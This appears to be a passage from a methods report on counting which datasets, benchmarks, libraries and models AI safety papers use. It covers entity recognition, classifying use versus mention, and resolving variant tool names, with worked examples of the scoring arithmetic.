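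Another common failure is marking too much. Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, used three fairly recent open models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, to extract claims about datasets and methods from papers on sentiment analysis. All three tended to find more claims per sentence than the human annotators did. A model asked to list every dataset may well mark too many as well, although extracting names is a different task from extracting claims.

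### The GSAP-ERE comparison

In *GSAP-ERE*, Otto, Gan and colleagues (2026) compared prompted models with trained recognisers on machine learning papers. They revised the labels in the 100 GSAP-NER papers and added 35,302 relations of 18 kinds, such as "trained on", "evaluated on" and "is compared to". Such relations would help to distinguish a model under study from a baseline. The revision raised the number of mentions by about 15%, to 62,619, so the first annotators had probably overlooked many.

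Agreement between annotators also rose, from 0.61 to 0.82 on exact matches. Part of that increase may be because both annotators in the second round started from the same existing labels and corrected them.

The trained systems used SciBERT and learned from 80 papers, with ten papers for tuning and ten for the final test. The best was HGERE, a network that learns to find entities and relations together. The prompted models were Qwen 2.5, in versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. All three ran in compressed form on the team's own server.

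The prompt for each sentence had five parts: an introduction to the task, definitions of the labels, step-by-step instructions, examples and the sentence itself. For entities, the prompt included ten examples, which a program picked from the training papers because they resembled the sentence and covered a variety of labels. A second prompt covered the relation between two entities and included one example. Every ordered pair had its own prompt, so a sentence with four entities needed twelve of these.

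| System | Entities, exact | Entities, partial | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGERE (trained) | 0.806 | 0.858 | 0.540 |
| PL-Marker (trained) | 0.726 | 0.777 | 0.414 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 0.444 | 0.591 | 0.101 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.420 | 0.569 | 0.072 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.405 | 0.550 | 0.064 |

All scores are F1. The relation scores require the right relation and the exact words of both names, but ignore the types of the two entities. If the types must also be right, HGERE falls to 0.469 and the larger Qwen model to 0.082. When types were ignored, agreement between the annotators on relations was only 0.581, so HGERE's 0.540 is close to human agreement.

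Exact matching puts prompted models at a disadvantage. The annotators followed detailed conventions, such as leaving out "the" before a name but including it in an informal mention, and a prompted model can learn these only from the prompt. Switching to partial matching raised the larger Qwen model's score by 15 points and HGERE's by 5. Examples also helped a great deal. On the tuning papers, the smaller Qwen model scored 0.191 with no examples, 0.341 with ten random ones and 0.409 with ten chosen ones, but 0.278 with twenty chosen ones. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

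The overall score is also an imperfect guide to how well a model would count tools, because it includes informal mentions and citation markers, which do not add to any tool's total. A model that found every named dataset but missed informal mentions such as "our approach" would lose points.

The difference in speed may matter more in practice. On the ten test papers, the trained system took 4 minutes and the prompted pipeline took 12 hours and 29 minutes on the same hardware. At those rates, 10,000 papers would take the trained system about three days and the prompted pipeline well over a year. The prompted pipeline probably spends most of its time on the pairs, which a project that only needs names could skip.

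Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so the 36-point gap may not hold for the best models of late 2026. Two 2026 studies cover related tasks. In *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave programs the entities in natural language processing papers and had them identify only the relations between those entities. A version of the open model T5 adapted to the task did best, with an F1 of 0.74 on abstracts and 0.70 on full papers, ahead of closed models prompted to reason step by step.

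In Verma and colleagues' study of claims, the three prompted models decided by majority vote whether a sentence contained a claim, and reached an F1 of 0.864. A much smaller encoder trained only on their votes reached 0.877. Prompted models can therefore now identify claims well, and a small model can learn to do so from their output. Neither study tests whether a current model can mark the names of datasets and methods, which a count of tools would require.

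### Language models as checkers

The World Bank's newest work on dataset mentions uses a large language model to prepare training data and a small model to do the extraction. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents*, Macalaba, Solatorio and colleagues (2026) worked with reports about refugees and about fragility, conflict and violence (FCV), for which they had few labelled texts. They first ran a small recogniser trained on research papers and set it to report even doubtful candidates. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to accept or reject each candidate in context and correct where the name began and ended. Finally, they retrained the recogniser on the result.

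They also added artificial sentences, some in contrasting pairs. In one pair, the recogniser should mark "LSMS" where it means the Living Standards Measurement Survey, but mark nothing in a sentence about "the LSMS team" training interviewers. A recogniser for AI safety papers would need similar pairs for "ARC", which can mean a benchmark of science questions or the Alignment Research Center.

The final test used 1,706 hand-labelled passages, of which 545 mentioned a dataset. Precision was 74.1% and recall was 70.5%. On the passages that mentioned a dataset, precision was 89.5%, so most false alarms came from the other 1,161 passages, as expected when mentions are rare. The recogniser wrongly found a dataset in 132 of those 1,161, or 11%.

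The recogniser performed worst on documents that describe planned projects, where it correctly found five datasets, missed three and produced eleven false positives. GPT-4o had checked 203 candidates from documents of this type and rejected 145, half of which were titles of projects or programmes. AI safety papers also contain many capitalised names of organisations, programmes and policy frameworks, so they may produce similar errors.

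The scoring was more lenient than in GSAP-ERE. A candidate counted as correct if at least half of the distinct words across it and the true name appeared in both. By that rule, "GPT-2" would match "GPT-2 small", even though "small" identifies the checkpoint.

Macalaba and Solatorio's study from earlier in 2026 shows how much a score depends on the test. Their recogniser had a precision of 99% and a recall of 83% on the World Bank's own research papers. In the later study, a different version had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 64.8% on papers from the same series. About three quarters of the passages in that later test mentioned no dataset.

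GPT-4o received only the candidates that the first recogniser had marked, so it could remove false ones but not add datasets that the recogniser had missed.

### From mentions to papers

The earlier calculation for a paper that names TransformerLens three times works for any number of mentions. A recogniser that finds each mention independently with probability *r* misses all *k* mentions of a tool in a paper with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. The paper therefore enters the tool's count with probability

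1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*.

| Mentions in the paper | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.998 | over 0.999 |

This favours tools that authors mention repeatedly in a paper. If 100 papers name a benchmark three times each and 100 papers name a library once each, a recogniser with *r* = 0.7 would find the benchmark in about 97 papers and the library in 70. If authors began to name the library twice, its count would rise to 91 with no change in use.

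Lafia, Fan and Hemphill (2022), in *A Natural Language Processing Pipeline for Detecting Informal Data References*, give an example of repeated mentions making datasets easier to find. They trained a recogniser on the names of social science datasets and tried it on one article about the political legacy of American slavery. They had identified by hand 31 sentences that referred to seven datasets or data series. The recogniser caught only 21 of the sentences (68%) but found all seven datasets. This fits the formula, which gives about a 1% chance of missing a dataset that appears in four or five sentences. But this is only one article, and it mentions its datasets unusually often.

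The formula is too optimistic because real misses are correlated. Suppose a recogniser never finds a fifth of the names because they are too unfamiliar, and finds each mention of the rest with probability 0.875. Its average recall for mentions is still 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But for tools named three times, its recall for papers is 0.8 × (1 − 0.125³), or about 0.80, instead of the 0.97 the formula gives. Repeating the names more often cannot raise this recall above 0.80.

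Macalaba and Solatorio measured recall for both passages and whole documents. Recall was slightly higher for documents, rising from 0.81 to 0.88 in one collection, from 0.83 to 0.87 in another and from 0.92 to 0.93 in a third. Under the formula, these gains correspond to between 1.05 and 1.3 independent mentions per dataset. Either most datasets were mentioned only once, or a system that missed one mention of a dataset tended to miss the others too. The recall figures alone are not enough to tell which.

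False positives also accumulate over a paper. At the World Bank recogniser's rate of 11%, a paper with 20 passages that mention no dataset has about a 91% chance of getting at least one false dataset. Most of these errors would probably be different strings, so they would add little to the count for a popular benchmark. But they would add many names that seem to occur in only one paper, which would make a field look more fragmented than it is.

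### Searching again for known names

Once a recogniser has found a name in one paper, a simple text search can look for it in the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network*, used this method to recover papers that their recogniser had missed. They studied algorithms in 7,397 papers published at the main natural language processing conference from 1979 to 2020. They counted only specifically named algorithms, such as support vector machines, and not general types such as "classification algorithms".

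The team trained its recogniser on 65,000 sentences that mentioned algorithms, and it reached an F1 of 0.964 on held-out sentences of the same kind. On 2,793 full papers, it marked at least one string in 64% of sentences. The team discarded the 16,108 strings that appeared in only one sentence and judged the other 13,711 by hand, with a professor deciding the doubtful cases. Only 1,988 (14.5%) were names of algorithms. Precision on the held-out sentences had been 0.970, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because, as with CZ Software Mentions, the first is a share of mentions and the second a share of distinct names.

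The team put the approved names and those from the older papers in a dictionary, then searched every paper for them. They found that 88% of the papers mentioned at least one algorithm.

The dictionary search recovers most of the missed mentions of popular tools. If 50 papers name a library once each and the recogniser finds 35 of them, the search can recover the other 15, as long as the spelling is the same. It helps much less with rare tools. A name must appear in two sentences to enter the dictionary, so a tool that occurs only once in the corpus is always left out. If the recogniser has to find both sentences, a tool that occurs twice gets in with a probability of only 0.7², or 0.49. The method therefore raises the counts of common tools and removes some rare ones, and both effects make a field look more concentrated. A dictionary also goes out of date, so a project that follows AI safety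 over several years would have to rebuild it for each new batch of papers and search the old papers again.

Short names need extra care because a text search ignores context. "EM", for example, can stand for the expectation–maximisation algorithm or something else. When a paper used an abbreviation without its full name, Wang and colleagues ignored the abbreviation unless it appeared in more than two sentences, in which case they read the paper themselves.

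The search also misses methods that authors describe without naming. To find those, one could ask a language model a direct question about each paper, such as whether the authors trained a linear classifier on a model's activations. That might find the papers that never use the word "probing", but someone would first have to decide which methods to ask about, and this approach would miss a new method until someone added it to the list.

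## Telling use from mere mention

Searching papers for known tool names finds mentions, but authors mention tools for many reasons. They may have run TruthfulQA on their own model, built a benchmark to replace it, argued that its questions are flawed, or listed it as related work. Only the first is clear evidence that they use the same tool as other researchers. Measuring convergence therefore requires deciding, for each tool a paper mentions, whether its authors used it.

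### Three ways of labelling purpose

Schindler and Dietze gave every software mention in SoMeSci one of four purpose labels. Any mention of a software name is an allusion. Usage and creation are kinds of allusion, and deposition is a kind of creation. They applied only the most specific label, so in practice "allusion" means that the sentence gives no sign that the authors used or made the software. The sentences below and the library ProbeBox are fictional.

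| Label | What the authors do | Example | Mentions in SoMeSci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allusion | Name software without saying they used it | "Libraries such as TransformerLens have made activation patching easier." | 321 |
| Usage | Use software in the study | "We cached the activations with TransformerLens." | 2,998 |
| Creation | Introduce new software | "We wrote ProbeBox to train linear probes." | 267 |
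| Deposition | Publish new software, with a licence or web address | "ProbeBox is available under the MIT licence." | 170 |

Criticism has no label of its own, so a sentence that only criticises a program is labelled an allusion. So is a sentence that compares two programs when neither was run for the paper.

Usage makes up 80% of the mentions, probably largely because the texts include only the methods sections of many articles. AI papers usually have a related work section, where most mentions would be allusions.

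The French Open Science Monitor, which the French research ministry uses to track how openly researchers publish, has a different scheme: it classifies each mention of software or data as usage, creation or sharing (Bracco, Jeangirard and colleagues, 2024, *How to build an Open Science Monitor based on publications?*). *Monitoring Open Science Beyond Publications*, by Bracco, frames these as three yes-or-no questions: did the research use the software or data, did the project create or contribute to it, and have the authors shared it? The classifiers are versions of LinkBERT, a relative of SciBERT, fine-tuned on Softcite and SoMeSci. SoFairOA's *software-mentions-models*, a public collection of models for the same task, has a separate model for each question.

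Separate questions about creation, use and sharing suit AI papers well. If authors introduce a benchmark, run five models on it and release its test questions, the answer to all three is yes. SoMeSci's labels would spread the same information over several sentences, and a sentence that covered both creation and usage could get only one of those two labels.

The World Bank framework by Macalaba and Solatorio classifies datasets by how central they are to the paper. A *primary* dataset is the main source of the analysis, a *supporting* one validates or complements the findings, and a *background* one appears only as context or earlier work. For TruthfulQA, examples of the three might be "we test every model on TruthfulQA", "we check our ranking against TruthfulQA" and "earlier work measured honesty with TruthfulQA". Primary and supporting mentions both indicate use, so a count of users would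 combine them.

### How well programs assign the labels

SoMeSci is the only one of these schemes with published scores for each label. The first program trained on it was the older network used as a baseline for finding names. A follow-up paper, *The role of software in science*, fine-tuned SciBERT to find names and classify the purpose of each mention at the same time. The table gives both models' results on the same test set, with the newer scores averaged over repeated training runs.

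| Label | Test mentions | Older network, F1 | SciBERT, precision | SciBERT, recall | SciBERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 438 | 0.80 | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.857 |
| Creation | 53 | 0.64 | 0.784 | 0.805 | 0.794 |
| Deposition | 28 | 0.65 | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.761 |
| Allusion | 71 | 0.29 | 0.603 | 0.464 | 0.522 |

The SciBERT scores count errors in finding the names, but the older scores do not, according to the follow-up, so the improvement is probably larger than it looks.

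Usage is the easiest label to guess, which makes an F1 of 0.857 for it less impressive. SciBERT found 89% of all software names with a precision of 0.876. If it had labelled every name it found "usage", its precision for usage would have been about 0.65. Judging the purpose of each mention raised that to 0.83 with almost no loss of recall, which is a worthwhile gain.

SciBERT is weak on allusions, which matter most for separating use from mention. If it found the names in allusions as often as other names, it correctly labelled only about 52% of the allusions it found (0.464/0.891), compared with 99% of the usages. It presumably labelled most of the other allusions as usage. The human labels for allusions are also less certain, because the two annotators agreed well (F1 of 0.84) but the sample they both labelled contained only about ten allusions.

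Bracco and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the French classifiers, though they say the underlying detection models could be better and that they are collecting corrections to retrain them. Macalaba and Solatorio report scores only for finding the datasets. They used a language model to write the training labels for usage context, with a short reason for each, and report no comparison with human labels. A classifier trained this way learns the language model's mistakes too. If the language model tends to call any dataset with a detailed description "primary", the classifier will probably do the same, and testing it on more labels from that language model would not reveal the problem.

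### One verdict from several mentions

A paper may name TruthfulQA in the introduction, under related work, and where it reports running the benchmark. The simplest rule counts the paper as a user if any mention is labelled "usage". This rule catches papers that report their use only once, but false positives accumulate over the mentions, as they do with recognisers. If the classifier mislabels each non-use mention as usage with an independent probability of 0.2, a paper that names the benchmark without running it has a 49% chance of being wrongly counted as a user after three mentions and a 67% chance after five. Papers that criticise a benchmark are especially likely to be miscounted, because they discuss it at length.

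A majority rule has the opposite fault, because it can miss real use. If a team describes a benchmark in three sentences and says in a fourth that they ran it, the rule will classify the benchmark as only mentioned.

A better approach is to judge all of a paper's mentions of a tool or dataset together. SoFAIR says the Softcite data were analysed this way, with all the mentions of a piece of software in an article grouped under one standard form of its name. Even when a single sentence is ambiguous, the group usually shows whether the authors used, created or shared the software. One could also give a language model every sentence in which a paper names TruthfulQA and ask once whether the authors ran the benchmark. SoFAIR reports no scores for the purpose labels, so it is unclear how much grouping helps.

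The French monitor's task is easier than counting how many papers use each tool. Its national indicator is the percentage of papers that share their data or software, among those that use and produce any. A paper that used six programs can be correctly classified as a software user even if the classifier misjudges five of them. In a measure of convergence, each of those five errors would remove a user from some tool's count.

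### A hundred papers that name a benchmark

Suppose 100 AI safety papers name a benchmark. The authors ran it in 55, cited it as related work in 35, and criticised it without running it in 10. Counting every mention as a use gives 100, nearly twice the true number.

A classifier that labels each paper once, with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity (the share of non-users it correctly leaves out) of 0.80, would count on average 49.5 of the 55 users and 9 of the 45 others, for a total of 58.5. The total is close to 55 partly because the two kinds of error offset each other. A weaker classifier, with the rates estimated above for single mentions, would have a recall of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.52, and would count about 76 users.

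The offsetting stops working when the benchmark becomes famous. Suppose that a few years later 300 papers name it and 90 of them ran it:

| | Early | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that ran the benchmark | 55 | 90 | 1.6 times |
| Papers that name it | 100 | 300 | 3 times |
| Count by the better classifier | 58.5 | 123 | 2.1 times |
| Count by the weaker classifier | 76 | 190 | 2.5 times |

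The number of papers that mention the benchmark without using it has risen from 45 to 210. Neither classifier has become worse, since each still mislabels the same fraction of these papers as using the benchmark. But because there are now more of them, only 66% of the papers that the better classifier labels as using the benchmark actually use it, down from 85% in the early period.

These numbers are made up, but there is good reason to expect the pattern. Running a benchmark takes work and suits only some studies, while almost any paper on a related subject can mention a famous benchmark in its introduction. An obscure library gets few such mentions. Raw counts therefore exaggerate the lead of well-known tools over little-known ones, and can make a field appear to be converging when its authors have only begun to cite the same names. The bias can reverse for tools so widely used that authors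 stop naming them, as with PyTorch.

### Cheaper signs of use

A project without a trained classifier could count only mentions in methods sections. Schindler and Dietze found that 86% of the software mentions in their full-text articles were in those sections. If that share held for the 55 papers that ran the benchmark, and each named it once, the rule would keep about 47 of them. It would also drop most papers that mention the benchmark only as related work.

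The rule would need changing for AI papers, because authors often explain their new technique under "Method" and put the models and benchmarks they ran under "Experiments" or in an appendix. Discarding mentions in the introduction and related work may work better than keeping only those in the methods section. Neither rule would reliably exclude the 10 critics, who may discuss the benchmark anywhere in a paper.

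Verbs are another sign of use, so a program can look for "we used", "we ran" or "we evaluated on" near the name. But the same verbs also describe other people's work. Macalaba and Solatorio's example of a background mention begins "Previous studies have used the LSMS dataset", which a search for "used" would count as use. Requiring "we" excludes that sentence but also misses many real uses. EPCC's *Scientific software citation intent classification using large language models*, an article from the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, gives a typical one: "Statistical analyses were carried out using Graphpad Prism, SPSS, Microsoft Excel and R." An AI paper may also say only "TruthfulQA scores fell by four points", with no verb of use.

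For benchmarks and models, appearing in a results table is probably stronger evidence of use than the verb in a sentence that mentions them. But authors sometimes copy a baseline's scores from an earlier paper without running the baseline themselves. Papers that introduce a benchmark also tend to include a table comparing it with older ones by size and subject, which a program could mistake for a results table. Libraries such as TransformerLens hardly ever appear in results tables, so relying on these tables would badly undercount them. This approach also requires tables to be kept when papers are converted to text, and some pipelines, including Macalaba and Solatorio's, remove them on purpose.

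These signs fail on different papers, so a project could accept the cases where they agree and send the rest to a person or a language model. If a paper links to its code, a line that loads the benchmark is better evidence of use than any of these signs.

### When the benchmark or model is the subject

AI safety papers are often about the tools they name. The TruthfulQA paper created the benchmark, shared it and ran models on it. The paper counts as a user under the French scheme, but its use of the benchmark isn't evidence that anyone else adopted it. If sixty teams each publish a benchmark and run only their own, every benchmark has one user and the field has no shared benchmark. A measure of convergence should therefore count creators separately from later users, which requires a classifier that records creation as well as use.

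Papers that audit a benchmark are harder to classify. Suppose 4 of the 10 critics had run the benchmark to show that its answer key was wrong. By SoMeSci's definition they used it, since it contributed to their study, and the number of users rises to 59. But they did not rely on it to measure anything. They belong in the count if the question is which benchmarks researchers work on, but not if it is which ones researchers trust as instruments.

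If a paper studies one model and uses another to grade its answers, SoMeSci's scheme would label both as usage, while the World Bank classes would label the first primary and the second supporting. But "primary" does not always mean the object of study, since both the models and the benchmark are central to a paper that ranks twenty models by their TruthfulQA scores. A count that depends on the distinction would need a separate label for whether the authors studied the model or dataset or used it to measure something else.

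Methods raise a further problem because authors can depend on a method they never ran. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An essay arguing that RLHF cannot make models safe may name it forty times without using it. A team that looks for deception in an RLHF-trained chat model has not run RLHF either, but its results depend on how RLHF changed the model. None of the three schemes has a label for this indirect use. Counting it would make nearly every paper on chat models an RLHF paper, but leaving it out would hide a method many of those papers share.

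## Deciding which names mean the same thing

After identifying which papers used a tool, researchers still have to match the tool's different names, so that papers containing "TransformerLens", "transformer-lens" or the library's old name, "EasyTransformer", count towards the same total.

Entity resolution can mistakenly split one tool across several names, each with only some of its users, or merge two different tools under one name and add their users together. Either error distorts how concentrated a field looks.

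### From spellings to tools

Most systems start by normalising the spelling. They put every name in lower case and remove spaces and punctuation, so "TransformerLens", "Transformer Lens" and "transformer-lens" all become "transformerlens". They keep digits, so "GPT-2" becomes "gpt2" rather than "gpt", which could be any model in the series.

The next step is to expand abbreviations. Authors often introduce one in brackets, as in "sparse autoencoders (SAEs)", so a program can collect these pairs and apply them to papers that use only the short form. Comparing spellings would miss this match because "SAE" and "sparse autoencoder" are spelled so differently.

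The program then gives each pair of remaining names a similarity score, usually between 0 and 1. It can compare the characters in the two names or their embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes from each name and sometimes from the surrounding text.

Clustering uses these scores to group the names. The simplest method links every pair that scores above a threshold, then puts all names connected by a chain of links in one group (the transitive closure). If A is similar to B and B is similar to C, this groups A with C even if they look quite different. Average linkage is less likely to do this, because it joins two groups only if their members are similar on average.

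Finally, the program can match the groups to a registry, such as PyPI, the main index of Python packages. Some registries also list alternative names. These lists are the most reliable way to connect "EasyTransformer" to "TransformerLens", if somebody has recorded the name change. A project on AI safety would probably have to keep its own list of name changes.

### How CZ Software Mentions grouped its strings

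In CZ Software Mentions, Istrate and colleagues found more than 200 different strings for MATLAB, more than 500 for BLAST, which compares biological sequences, and 1,361 for the statistics package SPSS. Some are authors' typing errors, such as "SSPS". The recogniser produced many others by including neighbouring words ("R package limma") or a reference number attached to the name ("scikit-learn81").

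The team collected likely synonyms from three sources and gave each pair a confidence value. Pairs from SciCrunch, a registry of research resources that lists alternative names, got 1. The team also paired package names from PyPI and two indexes of R packages with strings that combined the name with a word like "package" or "Python", and gave these pairs 0.99. For all other pairs, the team used Jaro–Winkler similarity, a character-based score that gives extra weight to a shared beginning, and kept only those that scored at least 0.97. The threshold was this high partly because the largest set of connected names had to fit in the computer's memory.

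The team then gave a confidence of 1 to pairs that were identical apart from digits and punctuation, and removed pairs containing broad terms such as "R package". The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then divided each set of connected names into groups, and the team named each group after its most frequent spelling.

Only 29% of the 1.12 million strings went into the resulting 97,600 entities:

| Outcome | Strings | Share of strings | Share of paper–software links |
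|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped into 97,600 entities | 323,561 | 29% | 78% |
| Had synonyms, but clustering gave no group | 404,493 | 36% | 13% |
| No close synonym | 393,057 | 35% | 9% |

The grouped strings cover 78% of the links between papers and software because they include the most common names. Many of the ungrouped strings are probably noise, but a real tool can also be among them if few papers name it and they all spell it the same way. A new AI safety library could easily be one of these tools. Dropping every ungrouped string would remove them from the count, so a project should check these strings and keep the real names as separate entities.

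To test the groups, curators labelled 5,884 pairs of proposed synonyms for 104 software names. The best version of the algorithm had a precision of 0.954 and a recall of 0.558 on these pairs, so it rarely joined the wrong names but missed nearly half of the true matches. Both figures are probably too high, because the team chose the algorithm's settings using the same pairs. The pairs also came from an earlier run of the algorithm, so a synonym that it had never proposed could not count as a miss.

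Istrate and colleagues also tried comparing embeddings, with poor results. Authors write about scikit-learn and SciPy in similar contexts, so the two names got similar vectors even though they are different libraries. TransformerLens and other interpretability libraries might well have the same problem.

### One package, more than a hundred citations

The best-known case of splitting comes from formal citations of lme4, an R package for fitting a common kind of statistical model to grouped data. *Challenges of measuring the impact of software* (Li, Chen and Yan, 2018) traced these citations and identified ten things that an author might cite for the package: three published articles, four unpublished manuscripts and three web pages.

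In the Web of Science citation database, the developers' article had 7,418 citations and the package's page on CRAN, the official R archive, had 4,157. Only three papers cited both, so counting citations to only one would have missed almost every paper that cited the other.

Citations of the CRAN page took more than 100 forms, with different authors, titles and years. One was anonymous, and another credited "Bates, B. H." instead of Douglas Bates. The Data Citation Index, which uses the CRAN page to represent lme4, captured only 259 citations, about 6% of those that Li and colleagues found for the page.

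After the article became the official citation for lme4 around 2014 and 2015, its citations rose and the page's fell. A count based on the page alone would show lme4 losing users, when authors had only changed what they cited. The same error can occur with names in running text. A project that didn't recognize EasyTransformer as the earlier name of TransformerLens would report that one library had replaced another.

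### The 2026 competition

The 2026 SOMD competition tested entity resolution for software through three tasks, described in NFDI4DS's *SOMD 2026*. In the first, teams grouped hand-labelled mentions from many papers into clusters, one for each program. The second used mentions that a recogniser had found, and the third used a much larger set of those.

Alkan, Grezes and colleagues (2026) describe the data and two of the systems in *Do Lexical and Contextual Coreference Resolution Systems Degrade Differently under Mention Noise?*. The training set for the first task has 2,974 mentions in 733 clusters. The largest cluster has 367 mentions, and 51.7% of the clusters have only one. Alkan and colleagues take this to mean that over half of all mentions stand alone, but single-mention clusters contain only about 13% of the mentions. On average, a cluster has 1.14 different spellings.

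That low average makes the task fairly easy. Matela and Krüger (2026) observe in *Semantic Centroids and Hierarchical Density-Based Clustering for Cross-Document Software Coreference Resolution* that each spelling in the data refers to at most one program. There are 837 spellings for 733 programs, so at most 104 programs can have more than one spelling. Grouping only identical strings would therefore get at least 629 of the 733 clusters (86%) exactly right.

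The scores were accordingly high:

| System | Hand-labelled mentions | Recogniser's mentions | Recogniser's mentions, large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matela and Krüger | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Alkan and colleagues, context-aware | 0.96 | 0.96 | Not entered |
| Alkan and colleagues, fuzzy matching | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Another team | 0.92 | 0.92 | Not entered |

Matela and Krüger computed an embedding for each mention from its name, its type and any details such as a version. They averaged the embeddings in each training cluster to make a list of known programs, then assigned each new mention to the nearest program if the two were similar enough. They grouped the rest with a clustering algorithm. Finally, they joined any mentions with the same normalised name. This took about two minutes on the largest set, which had 219,950 mentions.

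This system had two advantages that a project on AI safety would lack at first. Its list of known programs came from labelled data of the same kind as the test data, and that data already marked which names were abbreviations of others. To save time on the largest set, the team divided very large groups of mentions by first letter before clustering. That split would prevent the system from clustering "EasyTransformer" with "TransformerLens".

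The fuzzy matcher of Alkan and colleagues compares only the characters in the names, and links any two names whose similarity is above a threshold. Their context-aware system combines an embedding of the name with an embedding of up to ten sentences from the same paper that mention software. The extra context improved the score by only one point, which is unsurprising when most programs have a single spelling.

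### What CoNLL F1 averages

The scores in the table are CoNLL F1, the average of three F1 scores that measure different things. Suppose a program has to group four mentions from different papers: two of "TransformerLens", one of "EasyTransformer" and one of "Inspect". The first three name the same tool and should form one group, with "Inspect" in another, but the program puts "EasyTransformer" in a group of its own.

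| Part | What it compares | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | The links needed to hold each group together | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B³ | Each mention's group with its true group | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| CEAFe | Whole groups, each paired with its best counterpart | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The average is 0.73. MUC doesn't count "Inspect", because a group of one has no links. The program's B³ and CEAFe scores are both higher because it kept "Inspect" in a group of its own.

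That reward can be large. *Realistic Evaluation Principles for Cross-document Coreference Resolution*, by Cattan, Eirew and colleagues (2021), tested a dummy program that put every mention in its own group. On a collection of news stories, it scored 0 on MUC but 62.3 out of 100 on B³ and 54.0 on CEAFe, for an average of 38.8. They recommend leaving groups of one out of this score and measuring mention detection separately. Their best system's score fell from 81.0 to 48.6 when they left out groups of one, used mentions found by their own program and stopped sorting the stories by event first.

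For counting tools, CEAFe is probably the most useful of the three metrics because it gives every group the same weight. In MUC and B³, a program with 367 mentions affects the score far more than one with two. Every system in the competition scored lower on CEAFe than on the other two metrics, with the top three between 0.90 and 0.96 and the remaining system at about 0.86.

### When the recogniser makes mistakes

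Alkan and colleagues also damaged the training data on purpose to see how their systems would cope. In one test, they lengthened or shortened names, so that "MATLAB" might become "MATLAB for". In the other, they replaced names with those of other programs. The table shows CoNLL F1 by the share of mentions affected:

| Damage | System | None | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundaries | Fuzzy matching | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
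| Wrong boundaries | Context-aware | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Wrong program | Fuzzy matching | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Wrong program | Context-aware | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

Wrong boundaries hurt the fuzzy matcher more than the context-aware system, because every extra or missing character lowers the fuzzy matcher's similarity scores, whereas "MATLAB for" has almost the same embedding as "MATLAB". Replacing the names sharply lowers both systems' scores. The context-aware system loses more points, partly because its context comes from sentences that contain the replaced names. Alkan and colleagues therefore call the fuzzy matcher more robust to replaced names, but it doesn't outscore the context-aware system at any error level.

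The scores of 0.70 and 0.82 without damage are strangely low compared with 0.95 and 0.96 on the official test. The paper notes that the experiment used the training data, but the team had tuned the fuzzy matcher on that data, so this doesn't explain the lower scores. They also retuned it at each level of damage, which a project without labelled data could not do. The contrast between the two kinds of damage is easier to trust than the exact scores.

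### Why model names are harder

Ignoring version numbers works well for matching the names of biomedical software, but it can merge different AI models. It correctly matches "GraphPad Prism" with "GraphPad Prism 8", which are the same statistics program, but it would also match "Llama 2" with "Llama 3", which are different models.

The fuzzy matcher's formula shows what would happen. It finds the longest run of characters that two names share, repeats the search on either side of that run, and computes

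similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both names.

"GPT-4" has five characters and "GPT-4o" has six. Five match, so the score is 10/11, or 0.91. The competition did not test AI names, so the scores below are hand calculations, not published results. They compare the names exactly as written, and the threshold is the 0.83 that Alkan and colleagues chose for the first task.

| Names | Score | Matcher's decision | Right decision |
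|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 0.91 | Merge | Keep apart |
| Llama 2, Llama 3 | 0.86 | Merge | Keep apart |
| TransformerLens, transformer-lens | 0.84 | Merge | Merge |
| GPT-3, GPT-4 | 0.80 | Keep apart | Keep apart |
| EasyTransformer, TransformerLens | 0.73 | Keep apart | Merge |
| lm-eval, lm-evaluation-harness | 0.50 | Keep apart | Merge |

The last pair are the package name and the repository name of LM Evaluation Harness. No threshold gets every pair right. Merging those two names requires a threshold of 0.50 or lower, which would also merge every other pair in the table. Keeping "Llama 2" and "Llama 3" apart requires a threshold above 0.86, which would split the two spellings of TransformerLens. Lowercasing the names first raises the TransformerLens pair's score to 0.97, but it doesn't help with the renamed library or the shortened package name.

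Transitive closure makes the merging worse. "GPT-3" and "GPT-4" score only 0.80, too low to link them directly, but "GPT-3" links to "GPT-3.5" (0.833), "GPT-3.5" to "GPT-4.5" (0.86) and "GPT-4.5" to "GPT-4" (0.833). If all four names occur in the papers, they end up as one entity, along with "GPT-4o".

CZ's method would probably also make mistakes here. Its rule about digits seems to give "GPT-3" and "GPT-4" a confidence of 1, so it would merge two different generations of models. It would keep "GPT-4" and "GPT-4o" apart, although they belong to the same generation, because their Jaro–Winkler score of 0.967 is just below the threshold.

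A safer method would be to divide each model name into parts before comparing it. "Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct", for example, contains a family, a version, a size and a type of training. Two names would match only if all the parts that mattered for the count were the same. A short list of aliases could handle names like "lm-eval". Writing these rules takes some work, but it is practical because few model families appear often in AI safety papers.

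### Names that are also ordinary words

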